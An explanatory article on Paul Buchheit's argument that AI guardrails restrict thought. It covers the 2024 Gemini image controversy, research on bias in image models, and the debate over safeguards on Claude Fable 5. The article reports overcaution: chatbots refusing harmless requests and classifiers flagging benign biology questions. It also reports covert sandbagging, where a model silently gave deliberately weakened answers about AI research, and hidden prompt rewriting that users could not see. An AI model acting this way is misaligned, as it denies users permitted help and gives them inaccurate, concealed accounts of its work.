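# Paul Buchheit on censorship and political bias in AI chatbots

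## Paul Buchheit and the Google Gemini images of February 2024

Paul Buchheit (born 1977) is an American software engineer and investor who created Gmail, Google's email service. He also built the first prototype of AdSense, Google's system for placing ads on web pages. At a meeting on company values in 2000, he suggested the motto "Don't be evil", a phrase that another engineer, Amit Patel, had coined the year before. Buchheit left Google in 2006 and co-founded FriendFeed, a social networking startup that Facebook later bought. Since 2010 he has been a partner at Y Combinator, which funds and advises early-stage startups. He argues that rules about what AI may say amount to control over what people can think. He has also mocked Google's chatbot, Gemini, over its pictures of people, which caused a public row in February 2024. He made his fullest statements on the subject in two interviews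 in June and August of that year.

### Guardrails, refusals and rewritten requests

A guardrail is any training, instruction or filter that limits or steers what an AI model will produce. Developers create some guardrails during training, by rewarding certain answers over others. They add others around the finished model, such as a filter that blocks requests for violent pictures. Guardrails often result in a refusal, in which the model declines all or part of a request. Users can see a refusal, but prompt rewriting is much harder to spot because the product changes their request in a hidden step before the image model receives it.

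Most prompt rewriting has nothing to do with politics. *Rendering misrepresentation* (Baum and Villasenor, 2024) examined the expanded prompts used by DALL·E 3, OpenAI's image generator. DALL·E 3 had expanded "generate a banana" into a short paragraph about a ripe, unpeeled banana on a white background. But rewriting can also apply a policy. When Baum and Villasenor asked for "a group of rich people", the expanded text began with "a diverse group". When they asked for just "rich people", it didn't mention diversity, so the small change in wording seems to have determined whether the rule applied.

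OpenAI had begun adding such terms in July 2022, after critics complained about racial and sexual stereotypes in its pictures, according to Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024). That was about a year and a half before Google ran into trouble.

### From launch to pause

On 1 February 2024 Google announced image generation for its chatbot, then still called Bard, in notices such as *Gemini Pro in Bard now available in MENA along other features* (2024). Complaints rose sharply about three weeks later. The most quoted was that it was "embarrassingly hard to get Google Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist".

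Debarghya Das wrote that sentence, not Buchheit. The two are easy to confuse because both are former Google engineers and some coverage left out Das's name. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, credited the line only to "one former Google engineer". The Daily Dot's *Why Google’s new AI Gemini accused of refusing to acknowledge the existence* (2024) identifies Das as the author, although it misspells his first name. Slashdot's *Google Admits Gemini Is 'Missing the Mark' With Image Generation* lists his requests as Australian, American, British and German women, and all four returned women with darker skin. Das later described his surprise at the Australian pictures to Allyn (2024), in *Google races to find a solution*. The date of his first post is uncertain, but by 20 February he had added that others might get different results because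 the outputs were "probabilistic".

On 21 February other X users asked Gemini for pictures of historical figures. The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024) describes one request for a portrait of an American Founding Father that produced a Native American man in a headdress, a Black man, another darker-skinned man and an Asian man, all in colonial dress. Similar pictures of Vikings and popes followed. Elon Musk, who owns X and a competing AI company, shared the pictures and called Gemini "woke", a word critics use for products they think have progressive views on race and gender built in. Google replied the same day that showing a wide range of people was generally good but that Gemini was "missing the mark here". On 22 February it stopped Gemini from making any pictures of people.

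Google published its explanation on 23 February. Three days later Demis Hassabis, head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, said at a trade show in Barcelona that the tool would return within weeks, according to Reuters' *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks* (2024). Mobile Marketing Magazine's *MWC 2024* (2024) quotes him calling the push for variety a "well-intended feature" that Google had applied "too bluntly".

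Chief executive Sundar Pichai told staff in a memo on 27 February that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias", which he called "completely unacceptable". NPR's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* reports that he promised structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process, and more testing, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. Google confirmed to Hetzner (2024) that the leaked memo was genuine, according to *Sundar Pichai blasts Google staff for offending customers with Gemini AI bias*.

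The pause on generating pictures of people, expected to last a few weeks, lasted six months. Google announced the feature's return on 28 August, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). It came back first for paying subscribers writing in English, with a new image model, Imagen 3, according to Google's *New in Gemini*. Google still ruled out photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals, any depiction of minors, and excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. Gemini kept growing despite the affair, and in May 2026 Google put its regular users at 900 million, more than double the figure of a year before, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026).

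It is unclear how often Gemini went wrong in those three weeks. Before the pause, a Washington Post reporter asked for a beautiful woman, a handsome man, an engineer, a teacher and a few others, and got white people. The Daily Dot asked for the Founding Fathers and got several white men and one man of colour. Viral screenshots are a poor guide to frequency because people choose the strange results to post, but they do show that the failures happened on short, ordinary requests.

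### One request, step by step

The most detailed account of how the system worked is *Google's Culture of Fear* by Mike Solana, who runs the technology publication Pirate Wires and is openly hostile to Google's diversity policies. Solana relies on employees he does not name. In his example, a user types "show me an auto mechanic".

1. Gemini recognises that the user wants a picture and passes the request to a smaller language model whose only job is rewriting.
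2. That model turns the one request into several. One asks for an Asian mechanic laughing in overalls, another for a Black woman with a wrench, another for a Native American in a hard hat. It has learned to do this from examples that a third language model wrote, working from a pages-long Google text on diversity.
3. The image model checks the rewritten requests against ordinary safety rules, on matters such as self-harm and pictures of real people.
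4. It draws the pictures, checks them again and returns them to the user, who never sees the altered text.

For a mechanic, the result is harmless, if a little contrived. A request for "a 1943 German soldier" goes through the same steps. It doesn't mention race, so a rewriting model that looks only for missing detail will add it. Econlib's *An AI Bot Hallucinating About DEI* (2024) describes the four pictures that one such request produced: a very young man, an Asian woman, a Black man and a female medic, all in uniform. Allyn reports that Google had a filter against Nazi images, but a request for a 1940s German soldier got past it. The filter apparently reacted to the word "Nazi" rather than the subject of the image.

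Google has confirmed only part of this. In the company's public explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan wrote that Google "tuned" the feature to show a range of people, but he did not mention rewriting. Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, wrote that Google designs image generation to reflect its users around the world and would keep doing so for open-ended requests, but he did not say how. The company declined to answer The Washington Post's questions.

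The rest was inference at the time, some of it good. Ars Technica wrote that Gemini "seems to" insert terms, based partly on the fact that OpenAI's products did and partly on a user's claim to have got Gemini to describe its own instructions. The second reason is weak, since chatbots can invent such descriptions. Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's team on AI ethics, told The Washington Post that Google might be adding ethnic terms to requests, or might be generating, say, ten pictures, ranking those with darker skin first, and showing the top four.

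A trick that circulated among users supports the first explanation, that Gemini's prompts were being rewritten. Users asked for a historically accurate medieval English king "with a sign that says" and left the sentence unfinished. Words added to the prompt reportedly then appeared on the sign, which could not have happened if the system only ranked finished pictures by skin tone. Casey Newton, in Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures*, and Allyn both treated rewriting as established, and they were very probably right. The only evidence for the arrangement with three language models comes from Solana's unnamed sources.

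### The two faults Google named

The first fault Raghavan identified was that the tuning for variety "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". He separated three kinds of request. A request for a person walking a dog leaves the person's appearance open, so a worldwide product may reasonably show a range of people. A request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" specifies the person's race. A request for a historical figure also determines appearance, but through context. Gemini treated many requests for historical figures as if they left appearance open. The fix is harder to build than to describe, because the system has to know enough history to tell when variety would be a mistake.

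The second fault was excess caution. Over time, Raghavan wrote, the model became "way more cautious than we intended", mistaking harmless requests for sensitive ones and refusing them. The Daily Dot reports that one user who asked for "happy white people" got a short lecture on stereotypes instead, and that the same user said "happy black people" had worked.

Caution alone doesn't explain that difference. A model that was merely overcautious about race should have refused both requests, as Gemini did when The Daily Dot asked for a white person and then for a Black person. But Fox News reporters got pictures celebrating Native Americans and Asians, and found that white people seemed to be the only group Gemini would not show, according to Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures*. Raghavan wrote that Google never wanted Gemini to refuse any particular group,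 but he didn't explain why it refused one more often than others. Pichai came closer to an explanation four days later, when he used the word "bias", which Raghavan had avoided.

Neither fault explains Gemini's written answers, which drew criticism after the pictures had stopped. Asked whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm, a question no one had rewritten to add variety, Gemini replied that it was difficult to say.

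### Culture, haste or poor testing

Several former employees blamed the company's culture. Block and Reingold (2024) collected their accounts in *Google’s Woke AI Wasn’t a Mistake. We Know. We Were There*, for The Free Press, an American news site. Shaun Maguire, a partner at Google's investment arm from 2016 to 2019, said colleagues there put race and gender ahead of qualifications in hiring. David Kiferbaum, a business manager until 2023, recalled pressure to recruit minorities. Others said engineers had to state the "DEI impact" (diversity, equity and inclusion) of even tiny software fixes. An unnamed former AI researcher linked the culture to Gemini: "The model is just a reflection of the people who trained it." Google's investment arm called Maguire's claims "baseless and factually inaccurate".

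This is mostly evidence about hiring and office life. Maguire and Kiferbaum had both left before the launch, Maguire by almost five years. Solana's sources were closer to the product. They told him that the team had received warnings about "overdiversification" before release, and one said that diversity took up "probably half of our engineering hours". If these anonymous accounts are accurate, the pictures did not surprise the people who built the tool.

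Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, moved towards the cultural explanation within a week. He first accused Google of timidly bending history to avoid bad press. He changed his mind after reading Gemini's written answers, because a company that only wanted to avoid trouble would be unlikely to let its chatbot express such opinions. Das thought both culture and caution played a part. He remembered product managers at Google with a "narrow view of diversity", but he also told Allyn that the instruction was there for protection. Google's photo app had labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas in 2015, and the company did not want a repeat.

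Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, blamed haste. The timing offers some support for this, since Google launched a paid version of Gemini that same February and announced the next model a week later. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Newton that the job was solvable, but one that Google's staff "probably weren't given resources to do correctly in the time available." Willner was making an informed guess from outside the company. Haste is also consistent with Solana's report of early warnings, since a team in a hurry may ship a fault it knows about.

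Google's co-founder Sergey Brin mostly blamed testing. "We definitely messed up on the image generation", he told an audience in San Francisco, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported in *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’*. Yash Sheth, another former Google engineer, gave Allyn a reason that connects the testing explanation to the cultural one: long internal trials might miss such a problem because the testers were Google employees "in the same bubble".

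Brin said Google did not know why its model "leans left in many cases" and had not intended it to. He added that any text model, including ChatGPT and Musk's own Grok, would say things that feel "far left" if people tested it deeply enough. He gave no figures, but if models from companies with quite different politics do share the leftward lean, Google's office culture can't be its main cause. OpenAI was rewriting requests to add diversity before Google did, so Google's culture is needed to explain only why the technique went so far and why nobody stopped it, not why it existed.

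## Buchheit's argument that restricting AI restricts thought

On 9 August 2024, Y Combinator's podcast Lightcone released *Gmail Creator Paul Buchheit On AGI, Open Source Models, Freedom*. The hosts asked Buchheit why Google wasn't the dominant AI company when it had the data, the computers and the people. He said Google had been too frightened to release a chatbot until OpenAI went first and took the abuse. After that, he said, Google could offer a "more sanitized version" that "prohibits the existence of white people or whatever". He was joking about Gemini's pictures, which had caused a row almost six months earlier. Gemini still couldn't draw people of any race when the episode came out.

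The remark was an aside, and an exaggeration, since Gemini had drawn white people for some users. But it was part of a longer argument that Buchheit made in that episode and in an interview with Mike Solana of Pirate Wires, published on 18 June. He explained why companies like Google restrict their AI and, more ambitiously, argued that such restrictions could end up limiting what people are able to think.

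### Why Google was afraid

Buchheit explains Google's behavior by its incentives and gives little weight to the politics of its staff. He saw AI as threatening the company in two ways. A search engine earns money when people click on ads, so one that gives the right answer directly loses some of those clicks. He had made a version of this point on Twitter on 1 December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, writing that Google "may be only a year or two away from total disruption", as Fortune (2023) reported. The other threat, which he thought greater, came from regulators. A chatbot will eventually say something offensive, and a company with a search monopoly to protect has a lot to lose when that happens.

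His evidence about Google's AI work is second-hand, because he had left the company long before the events he describes. He told the hosts that Google didn't allow its own researchers to use an early image model for pictures of people. He also said that the team behind an early chatbot, later called LaMDA, had to rename it because its original name was a human one.

Buchheit told Solana in *Paul Buchheit, Gmail's Architect* that every new Google product had to pass the launch checklist. The list only grew, he said, because adding an item gave somebody power over other people's launches. The team behind iGoogle, a personalised home page, added its own product to the list, so nobody could launch anything without first building an iGoogle widget. Buchheit's own product, Gmail, launched in 2004 with advertising matched to the content of messages. Newspapers wrote that Google was reading people's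 email, and the company added new checks to the list to prevent another launch like it.

Buchheit calls the people who gain power by preventing risks "gatekeepers", and those who build new things despite the risks "insurgents". He considers "Don't blow up the goldmine" a rational policy for people who work in a goldmine, and he accepts that a large company needs some gatekeepers. But he objects that they count the harm they prevent and ignore the good they also prevent. Solana goes further in *The Tech Insurgent's Battle for the Future*, writing that gatekeepers always take over a company in the end, and then it dies. Google has so far survived. Buchheit's two-year deadline ran out in December 2024, and Gemini has kept growing since.

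Fear easily explains refusals, but Gemini's altered pictures are harder to explain. A company that was merely afraid could have kept the ban on drawing people, which treats every race alike. Google instead launched a feature that drew people and steered who they would be. Fear can still explain that if Google dreaded one kind of complaint more than others, and it probably did after the 2015 scandal over its photo app. If so, the precaution was expensive, since Fortune (2024) put the resulting selloff in the stock of Google's parent company, Alphabet, at $90 billion. Google then went back to banning pictures of people, the same rule that Buchheit says its researchers had worked under.

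Others also pointed to incentives, but without Buchheit's theory of gatekeepers. Platformer argued during the row that technology companies were undermining trust in their chatbots by trying to avoid public-relations crises, and that they should loosen the guardrails.

### From a chatbot's rules to a person's thoughts

Taken together, the two interviews show Buchheit's larger argument. He expects people to increasingly use AI to work out what they want to say, so whoever sets the AI's rules will limit what they can think and therefore what they can say. In his view, a right to free speech does little for people who can't form the idea in the first place. He also expects laws that make companies liable for harm to push them to add more rules. He concludes that this power must be spread out through open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Like many people, he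 calls these models "open source".

Buchheit's forecast about how people will use AI is plausible. In his December 2022 Twitter thread, he imagined AI replacing the browser's search bar and completing a person's thought or question as they typed, according to BGR and the Taiwanese site TechNews. He was then describing a threat to Google's profits. By June 2024, the idea worried him for a different reason. He told Solana that AI would be part of "our ability to compose thoughts" and of the moderation systems that decide which posts other people see.

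A restricted AI doesn't necessarily restrict thought. Buchheit built Google's first "did you mean" feature, and he recalls that the spelling software behind it suggested changing TurboTax, the name of a tax program, to "turbot axe". A user could see the suggestion was silly and ignore it. Similarly, a user knows when a chatbot has refused and can do the writing without it or ask elsewhere. Prompt rewriting and slanted answers are more worrying because they can go unnoticed. Buchheit doesn't separate these cases, but his argument is much stronger against hidden steering than against refusals.

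Buchheit told Lightcone that free speech is "meaningless" without the freedom to compose the ideas one wants to communicate. That is too strong, because people who write without AI still get plenty of use out of it. He also invokes the First Amendment, which restrains the American government but doesn't oblige private companies to help anyone write. The appeal to free speech therefore works best against government rules. It could extend to companies' own rules if AI became so much a part of ordinary communication that people couldn't practically avoid it, as Buchheit expects.

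### When users can switch

Buchheit's argument is weakest where he moves from a single company's rules to control over everyone. People who disliked Gemini's pictures in February 2024 could use another image generator. They could also complain, and Google switched the feature off within days, though no law required it to.

Buchheit told Solana that when gatekeepers take over an old company, insurgents start a new one and beat it, and that this is "the reason the market works". Government is different because people are "kind of stuck with it". His argument therefore doesn't require that Google's rules alone could control what anyone thinks. He uses "lockdown" to mean that the government or a few large companies decide what everybody's AI may say, which would require some pressure that acts on all the companies together.

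Switching to another company's AI protects users only if its restrictions differ. They may not, because companies may copy each other or fear the same critics. A user who left Gemini for OpenAI's image generator, for example, would have met a milder version of the same policy.

Buchheit discusses liability more than any other pressure to restrict AI. When the Lightcone hosts raised SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, he and Garry Tan, one of the hosts, compared holding developers responsible for misuse to jailing a car's designer because a drunk driver hit someone. Buchheit said that companies facing unlimited liability would put in "really draconian guardrails". This is plausible because a harmful answer can lead to a lawsuit, whereas a needless refusal usually only irritates the user, so a cautious lawyer will prefer the refusal.

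But a law that makes companies liable for harm from cyberattacks or weapons gives them no direct reason to suppress an unpopular theory about a virus. Buchheit's conclusion follows only if the law counts offensive speech as harm, or is so vague that companies restrict speech to be safe. He told Solana that rules about "preventing harm or whatever" would expand in one of these ways, and he believes this because of what happened to social media.

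Since then, the concentration of power over AI has become easier to see. In June 2026 the US government prohibited foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models. Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, feared this might be the start of wider regulation. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a letter published that month by the education company DeepLearning.AI, said that both the government and Anthropic had shown their power to restrict what others can do with the most capable models. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group, reported complaints from paying customers that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was downgrading them to a lesser model over harmless questions, including one about mitochondria, and called this a "censorship script".

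A question about mitochondria has no political content, so that case looks like excess caution about biology. The ban on foreign users concerned who could use the models at all. Neither case involved suppressing an opinion, which Buchheit fears most, but both support his more basic point that a government or a single company can now decide what a great many people may do with AI.

### The lab leak and the sale of Twitter

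Buchheit's main precedent is the debate over the origin of COVID-19. "Why were we not allowed to discuss the lab leak?" he asked Solana, referring to the theory that the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. He blamed a "network of control" in which somebody labels the theory racist, advertisers such as Disney don't want to appear next to racism, and the platforms remove it without anyone giving an order. He expects the same to happen to AI, with legal liability replacing pressure from advertisers. On Lightcone he called the silence "catastrophically bad", arguing that a society that can't make sense of the most important event in the world can't make sense of anything.

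Facebook did remove such posts for a time. In February 2021 it announced that it would take down claims that the virus was man-made or manufactured, and it dropped the rule about three and a half months later, on 26 May. But Buchheit's "not allowed to discuss" is an overstatement. The rule did not cover every version of the theory, since a natural virus can also escape from a laboratory, and scientists and journalists were debating the theory in public while the rule was in force.

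The way the rule ended supports Buchheit's argument better than how long it lasted. Facebook lifted it on the same day that President Biden announced a new intelligence review of the virus's origin. The official attitude had changed without any sudden change in the evidence that day, and what people could post on the largest social network changed with it. Something similar could plausibly happen with a chatbot whose developer relies on official guidance to decide what counts as misinformation.

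According to Platformer's summary, the plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri* alleged that the Biden administration had coerced social media companies into removing vaccine misinformation and election conspiracy theories. The Supreme Court ruled in June 2024, eight days after Solana published the interview, that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, so it never decided whether the pressure amounted to censorship. Buchheit's theory of a "network of control" doesn't require government coercion, since advertisers and nervous managers could produce the same result. The theory is therefore hard to refute, because companies that arrive at the same rule independently look much like companies under a common influence.

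Buchheit's early interest in Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, now X, was mostly about management. On The Social Radars, a podcast hosted by Y Combinator's Jessica Livingston and Carolynn Levy, he recalled meeting about ten Twitter executives when he was trying to sell FriendFeed to the company. They seemed to see engineering as just one department among ten, and all of them had left within a year. He thought it would be "fun to watch" Musk try to turn Twitter into an engineering company.

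By June 2024 Buchheit saw Musk's takeover of Twitter as a rescue of free speech. He said people have some freedom of speech only because "a really crazy billionaire" spent $44 billion on a whim. Twitter had locked the account of the Babylon Bee, a satirical site, for naming a transgender government official its "man of the year", and according to Solana, this provoked Musk to buy the company.

Musk's purchase of Twitter is an awkward example for someone who wants to spread power out, because it made the platform's rules depend on him. Buchheit seems to recognise the problem, since he calls the purchase unlikely and wants AI to rest on something no owner can take back.

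### A danger that he grants

"AI is truly dangerous, I agree there is potential for harm," Buchheit told Solana, but he added that "centralizing makes it more dangerous". He has apparently held this view for about a decade. Around 2015, when Musk was warning that AI might kill everyone, Sam Altman, who then ran Y Combinator, asked Buchheit whether they should push for regulation. Buchheit said that would make things worse, and that they would have more influence if they built the technology themselves. Those discussions helped lead to OpenAI, which began as part of a Y Combinator research project.

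The worst outcome Buchheit describes is a totalitarian system that nobody can escape because the AI censors even people's thoughts. Humans would become "zoo animals". If that is the main danger, his reply makes sense, because a world where only a tyrant has powerful AI is worse than one where many people have it.

Giving everyone access to a model increases other dangers. If it could help one person make a weapon that kills thousands, more people might try to make one. Buchheit doesn't deal with this case in either interview. He likes open source because it is "uncontrollable", but that also means a developer can't take back a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. Dellinger (2026) reports in *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, made this objection in July 2026, when he wrote that the open approach makes AI "ungovernable".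 Ball said he might still accept the added risk from the models available then.

In June, Buchheit told Solana that the people asking for regulation didn't have bad intentions. He was less generous on Lightcone in August, when he said that "doomers" are always on the side of control and traced them back to *The Population Bomb*, the 1968 book that predicted mass famine. He was the fourth of five children, and he remembers hearing that strangers gave his mother nasty looks in shops. The famines didn't come, but a failed forecast about food is very weak evidence that a forecast about AI is wrong.

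### Open models and who pays for them

Buchheit calls open source a "litmus test" for freedom, and his model is Linux, the free operating system. Google ran on Linux in its early days because it couldn't afford a Windows licence for every machine, and the Gmail team once changed the core of the system to fix a problem. Anyone who dislikes how Linux is run can take the code and make another version.

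An open-weight model gives people some of the same freedom. They can run it privately, study it and train it further, and the original developer can't change the rules later. But they can't easily build the next model themselves. Another Lightcone host, Jared Friedman, asked where large open models would come from if each cost a billion dollars to train and Meta, then the main American supplier, stopped giving them away. Buchheit agreed that this was "an unanswered question" and that the expense was "inherently centralizing". He hoped for cheaper hardware, better learning algorithms and a legal right to build open models. He also wanted a coalition of supporters, so that open models wouldn't depend entirely on Meta.

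That is a serious concession, because as long as training is so expensive, open models depend on organisations that are rich enough to make them and have their own reasons for giving them away. Tan guessed that Meta wanted to reduce its rivals' profits. Buchheit saw nothing wrong with that, but a company that gives a model away for strategic reasons can stop doing so when its strategy changes.

Some of the most important open-weight models have since come from China, where Buchheit thought good models were impossible. "You can't build a model in that environment", he said on Lightcone, because a model asked about the Tiananmen Square massacre "has to lie to you". He thought America was ahead because of its freedom. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that reportedly matched Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on benchmarks, Dellinger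 writes. Ball found it about as good at long coding tasks as the best public models from the first quarter of that year, and he didn't think copying from American models could explain its performance.

So the claim was wrong as he stated it. Chinese developers might have done even better without censorship, but it clearly doesn't prevent them from building excellent models. This is probably because very little of what makes a model useful depends on forbidden subjects. For example, a model can write good software even if it evades every question about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown.

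Chinese models do have political restrictions. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. The center belongs to a rival government, but its finding is unsurprising because Chinese law requires public chatbots to follow the state's political line.

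Even a completely open model can have a censor's rules trained into it, which complicates Buchheit's case for open source. Outsiders can remove those rules by retraining the model, which they could not do with a closed one. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. This is probably the best example of what Buchheit wants from open source, but it took a company with engineers and money, and anyone who downloads the original still gets the censored answers.

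Kimi K3 also started the political fight that Buchheit had anticipated. Masnick (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that the Trump administration considered banning or limiting open-weight models, and that the chipmaker Nvidia organised an open letter defending them. OpenAI and Google were not among the first signatories but signed within days. Anthropic, which had never released an open-weight model, had not signed by the end of July.

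## The case for guardrails in chatbots

Buchheit treats guardrails as restrictions that companies impose on otherwise free AI. Many defenders of guardrails reject this premise because they think a model has a slant before anyone adds a rule. No one has published a prominent reply to Buchheit by name. The defenders were answering Elon Musk, angry users or officials in Washington, but their arguments also apply to criticism like Buchheit's.

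### What models draw by default

An image generator learns from huge numbers of captioned pictures, mostly from American and European websites, and reproduces what they usually show when a word appears in the caption. In 2023 The Washington Post tested Stable Diffusion XL, an open-weight image model, by asking for a person receiving social services. The model drew only non-white people, most of them with dark skin. According to official figures, 63% of food stamp recipients were white and 27% were Black. Food stamps are only one kind of social service, so the comparison is loose, but that can hardly explain why the model drew no white people.

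Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026), in *GLEaN*, tested the same model with 40 prompts, including "a welfare recipient", "a felon" and "a banker". For each prompt they generated many portraits, aligned the faces and combined them by taking the median value of every pixel. The combined portraits of criminal and marginalised people had significantly darker skin, and those of white-collar workers had lighter skin. The type of identity explained 59% of the variation in skin tone. Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan (2025), in *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion’s Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones*, reported that across 93 stigmatised identities the model drew skin 13.53% darker than earlier versions of Stable Diffusion had.

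Models newer than Stable Diffusion XL also have strong defaults. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) prompted Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 to draw "a person", "a human being", "an individual" and "someone". Software classified 96.4% of the 3,200 people in the pictures as white. It classified none of the 1,600 people in Google's pictures as Black or Asian, two years after Gemini had trouble drawing white people.

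Google's model drew women 94% of the time, while OpenAI's drew men 71% of the time. With OpenAI's model, changing "a human being" to "someone" in the prompt cut the share of men from 99% to 28%. It would be odd to call such arbitrary defaults neutral. But both are commercial models that their makers have already tuned, so the test can't show what either would draw without correction. Balestri also used the companies' developer interfaces, which may leave out steps that the consumer apps add.

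Mucher, Pham and colleagues compared three models with the American census in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026). They made 100 pictures for each of 150 prompts, which named an occupation, a place or a surname. All three models drew too few Black people. Google's Imagen 4 Fast did so on every prompt for which the true Black share was above 5%, including "a person from Baltimore". Two of the models drew too many white people, while the third, a recent version of Stable Diffusion, drew too few. These errors don't reliably shrink as models improve. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) found that the white share rose slightly between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

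Mucher and colleagues decline to say what a fair model should draw. About 5% of American lawyers are Black. A school might want a model's pictures of lawyers to match that figure, or it might want its pupils to see a higher proportion of Black lawyers. Somebody has to choose, even if they choose to leave the model as it is.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks removing the guardrails would reveal an unbiased model. It is a weaker answer to Buchheit, who worries about who chooses the guardrails. A bias in the original model also doesn't justify every attempt to correct it. Margaret Mitchell, the former Google ethics researcher, told The Washington Post that developers should focus on choosing better training data instead of patching a model afterwards. Companies tend to patch because it is cheaper.

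### Preventing injury

Lawsuits over the deaths of children are a different argument for guardrails. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots with fictional personalities, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on one of its chatbots and that the company had failed to protect minors. Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was to blame. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed suicide with him at length and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had repeatedly urged him to get help, but it has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

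A rule against encouraging suicidal teenagers to kill themselves limits what a chatbot may say but doesn't stop the teenagers from thinking or saying anything, so Buchheit's argument has little force against it. A badly designed rule could still do harm. For example, a filter that blocked every mention of suicide would also turn away a novelist or a grieving parent.

The same problem of where to draw the line arose on a much larger scale with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, a version with some safeguards lifted that went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. In Fable, smaller AI systems called classifiers look for risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry. At launch, they passed these requests to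 an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and users saw a notice of the switch.

Anthropic had deliberately blocked nearly all biology requests to Fable. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company's tests showed that Fable could give someone developing a biological weapon help they couldn't get anywhere else. Dangerous work can look very much like medicine. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came out of research on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic did not yet have a classifier that could tell the two apart well. It could release Fable with a crude classifier or delay the release for everyone, including programmers with no interest in biology, by weeks or months.

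The crude classifier flagged a question about mitochondria, which became the best-known complaint. It also flagged a question from Ben Thompson of Stratechery about a study linking GLP-1 weight-loss drugs to a lower risk of breast cancer, and, according to Silicon Canals, questions about mRNA vaccines and prions. David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, said on the All-In podcast that technology companies would decide whether each user was "worthy" and censor the answers accordingly, which he called "very Orwellian". Michael Morris, the director of MRC Free Speech America, compared the situation to the pandemic and accused Anthropic of selling "censorship in the name of safety".

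"Censorship" poorly describes what happened to the mitochondria question, because the user knew about the switch and could get an answer from Opus. Sacks had a stronger point about unequal access. Anthropic now has a verification programme that gives life science professionals looser safeguards, so it does decide who counts as a life science professional. Suppliers of dangerous pathogens also check their customers, but unlike Anthropic, they don't answer the public's questions about breast cancer.

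Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic's head of product management, Dianne Na Penn, acknowledged at launch that the safeguards would block some benign requests. Over the summer the company rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it. On 7 August it announced that biology requests were triggering about 85% fewer switches to the weaker model. Fable still wouldn't help with virology, toxicology or molecular design, so professional biologists gained little.

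That figure is good news for users, but it also suggests that most of what the first classifier caught was harmless. During the Gemini row, Marcus argued in *Has Google gone too woke?* that guardrails were unlikely to get much better anytime soon. The launch of Fable supports his view that guardrails are hard to build, although Fable's improved a good deal in two months. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* still tells users to expect frequent switches, even in routine security work. The classifiers also read files and search results, so a user can trigger one with someone else's words.

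Anthropic's apology that June concerned another restriction. Fable's classifiers also flagged requests about building advanced AI, and the model then gave a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect 0.03% of traffic. Dean Ball, then at a think tank, called it "secret sabotage", and by the next day the company had promised to make the restriction visible. Goldman also quotes Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, objecting that Anthropic could still use its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere. This is much closer to what Buchheit fears than the mitochondria case, because users couldn't tell that the answer was worse and the company that had weakened it stood to benefit.

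### The company's own freedom of speech

Buchheit invokes the First Amendment on behalf of people who write with AI, but companies can also invoke it against the government. A newspaper exercises its freedom of speech when it rejects an article, even if the writer finds the rejection unfair. On this view, Google was entitled to decide what Gemini would draw, and the threat to free speech would come from a law ordering Google to make it draw something else.

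The Supreme Court gave this argument some support on 1 July 2024, thirteen days after Solana published his interview with Buchheit. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, it said that a social media company expresses itself when it selects and arranges posts in a feed, and that a state may not override those choices just to get a better balance of opinions. The case was about posts by people, and the Court did not decide whether a chatbot's answers are anyone's speech.

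Mucher and colleagues apply similar reasoning to image generators. They write that if a public body required AI companies to meet demographic targets, it could be forcing the companies to express a message they would not otherwise choose. The requirement would survive a legal challenge only if it were narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The same test would presumably apply to a law requiring Gemini to depict more white people.

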